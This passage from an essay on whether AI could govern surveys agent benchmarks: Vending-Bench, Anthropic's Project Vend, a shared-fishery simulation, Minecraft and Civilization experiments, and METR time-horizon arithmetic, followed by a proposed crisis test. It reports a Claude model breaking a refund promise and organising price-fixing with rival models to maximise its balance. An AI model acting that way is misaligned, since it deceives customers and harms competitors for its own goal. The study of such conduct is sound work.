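Running a small shop is a better test in one respect, because the owner has to do several different jobs over a long period. In *Vending-Bench* (2025), Axel Backlund and Lukas Petersson of Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems, had language models run a simulated vending machine. Each model began with $500 and paid a daily fee of $2. It had to find suppliers, order stock by email, set prices and collect the money.

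Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet finished with an average of about $2,200, compared with about $840 for the one person who tried, but it lost money in its worst run. Every model had runs in which it misread a delivery date or forgot an order and then failed to recover. In one, a Claude model decided that the business had closed, then tried to report the continuing daily fee to the FBI as a crime. The failures did not coincide with the models' memory filling up, so running out of memory probably wasn't the main cause.

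Anthropic and Andon Labs then let a model run a real shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month in 2025. According to Anthropic's *Project Vend*, Claude Sonnet 3.7 found suppliers for unusual products and resisted requests for dangerous ones. It also sold metal cubes below cost, gave discounts to almost anyone who asked and lost money overall. Newer models did much better in a second phase later that year. Helpful additions included better tools and a requirement to check costs and delivery times before making an offer. A second AI acting as chief executive was much less useful because it shared many of the shopkeeper's weaknesses.

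By February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 was finishing a simulated year in a harder version of the test, again starting with $500, with about $8,000. It also promised a customer a refund and didn't send it, and when it competed with other models, it organised an agreement to keep prices high. Both actions served the goal it had been given, which was to maximise its bank balance. A government using such a system would have to worry about what the system might do to improve an unemployment figure.

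Newer models are stronger still, so early mistakes such as selling below cost are weak evidence of what AI can do in late 2026. But the tests cover only a tiny part of what a government does. Unlike a government, a shop can refuse a customer or close down, has one accepted measure of success, and has no authority over anyone.

### Governing simulated societies

Other experiments have given models a society to manage, usually a very small one. In *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024), five copies of a language model shared a lake containing 100 tonnes of fish. Each month they decided how much to catch and discussed the results. The remaining fish then doubled, up to a maximum of 100 tonnes. If each copy takes 10 tonnes, 50 are left and the lake fills up again. If each takes 12, the stock falls to 80 tonnes in the second month and 40 in the third, which is less than the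 monthly catch of 60 tonnes, so the fish run out.

Most of the models overfished. Even the best preserved the shared resource in fewer than 54% of runs across fishing and two similar problems. The models did better when prompted to consider what would happen if everyone acted the same way. The models of 2024 could discuss cooperation and still fail to work out what it required. More recent models might well pass, because the calculation is simple, but the experiment shows why discussing policy fluently is poor evidence that a model can govern.

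*Project Sid* (2024), by the AI company Altera, put language-model agents in the video game Minecraft under a constitution and a tax on their possessions. The agents voted on changes to the tax law, and when the rate fell, they paid less. The researchers had written the original constitution and designed the voting process, so the agents were running political institutions that people had set up.

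The strategy game Civilization V covers more of what a government does, since its players manage cities, research, trade, diplomacy and war over thousands of simulated years. *Vox Deorum* (2025) used language models to choose a civilisation's broad strategy and left the detailed moves to the game's ordinary software. Over 2,327 games, the combination was competitive with the existing software. This is Drexler's division of labour on a small scale, with a broad system setting the direction for narrow ones. But the narrow software could already play the whole game on its own, and the game has fixed rules and definite ways to win. The result therefore supports the division of labour as a practical design but does not show that governing requires it.

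The citizens in all these societies are programs that can only do what the simulation allows. None of the experiments included both real people who could refuse to cooperate and crises that the designers hadn't thought of.

### A four-year term as a time horizon

METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, measures how long a task a model can complete. It times skilled people on a set of tasks, has the model attempt the same tasks, and fits a curve to the results:

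$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/H)^{\beta}}$$

Here *t* is how long the task takes a person, and β controls how quickly the model's success rate falls as tasks get longer. *H* is the model's 50% time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. In May 2026 METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gave an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview a horizon of at least 16 hours.

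Someone who works 40 hours a week for 50 weeks a year works 8,000 hours in a four-year term. The number of times the horizon would have to double to reach that length is

$$n = \log_2\frac{8{,}000}{16} \approx 9$$

Recent estimates, including one by the UK's AI Security Institute in May 2026, put the doubling time at about four months. At that rate, nine doublings would take three years, which leads to 2029. The result changes a good deal with the assumptions:

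| Assumption | Doublings needed | Years from May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| One person's working hours, doubling every 4 months | 9 | 3 |
| The same, doubling every 7 months | 9 | 5 |
| A ministry of 1,000 people, doubling every 4 months | 19 | 6 |
| One person's hours with 99% success, doubling every 4 months | 15 | 5 |

METR estimates that the doubling time was seven months from 2019 to early 2025. The third row includes the work of other people that a head of government relies on. A ministry with 1,000 staff works 8 million hours over four years, and a machine that replaced all of them would have to do that work too. The last row uses the philosopher Toby Ord's suggestion that a model has roughly the same chance of failing in each minute of a task. If so, a model needs a 50% horizon about 69 times as long as a task to complete it with 99% reliability.

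None of these dates is a forecast of when AI could govern. METR's tasks are mostly in software, where a program can often check whether the result is right. A system with a 50% horizon of 8,000 hours would also fail at half of the tasks of that length, and running a government requires much higher reliability. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, so the starting point is uncertain too, and the true horizon may already be much longer.

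A term in office also consists of many shorter tasks rather than a single 8,000-hour one, and leaders can often correct a mistake before it ruins everything else. That could make governing easier than the calculation implies. But METR gives a model a defined task, while a head of government also has to notice which tasks need doing. The calculation shows how quickly length alone might stop being an obstacle if the trend continued, but it doesn't measure breadth.

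### A test of governing ability

A direct test would put a system in charge of a simulated state and measure how well it handled events that neither it nor its developers could have prepared for. An independent panel could write the crises after training ended and keep them secret until the test began. Past crises wouldn't be enough, because the system's training data may include their outcomes.

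Each crisis should affect several policy areas, and the system should have to discover the connections between them itself. The queues at the standpipes are a small example. Testers would need to score each area as well as overall performance, because a high score on the budget could otherwise hide a collapse in the hospitals. They could also move a crisis to another area without warning, for instance by having a court strike down the emergency rules.

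The test would have to last long enough for early decisions to cause later problems. A simulated term of four years could pass in a few months of real time if the testers skipped quiet periods. Unlike in a series of separate one-day exercises, the system would have to remember its promises, change policies that weren't working and deal with the consequences if it had borrowed too much in the first year.

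Ordinary simulations limit people to moves that the programmers have thought of. Prussian officers had a similar problem with their war games in the nineteenth century, and some of them replaced much of the rulebook with an experienced umpire who could judge any move a player invented. In a government test, people could act as voters, union leaders, judges and tax evaders, and umpires could decide what followed from their actions. The participants should have real money at stake and disagree about what the state ought to do, so that the system has to choose between goals instead of maximising a score the testers have set.

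The testers would also have to account for any human help. If an engineer added a missing category to the water program or an official corrected an unlawful order, the test would be measuring the people and software together. The system could still consult experts and give instructions to staff, as any government does, but it would have to decide whom to ask and what to do with the answers. Staff would carry out lawful instructions as written and report what happened, without correcting bad instructions themselves.

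Teams of experienced politicians and civil servants could face the same crises, some with narrow tools and some without, to show what a competent human government would achieve. The same test could compare a general model, a fixed collection of narrow programs, and a collection that could build new programs. Testers could run each one until it met a problem it couldn't handle without human help, then record how long that took and what kind of help it needed.
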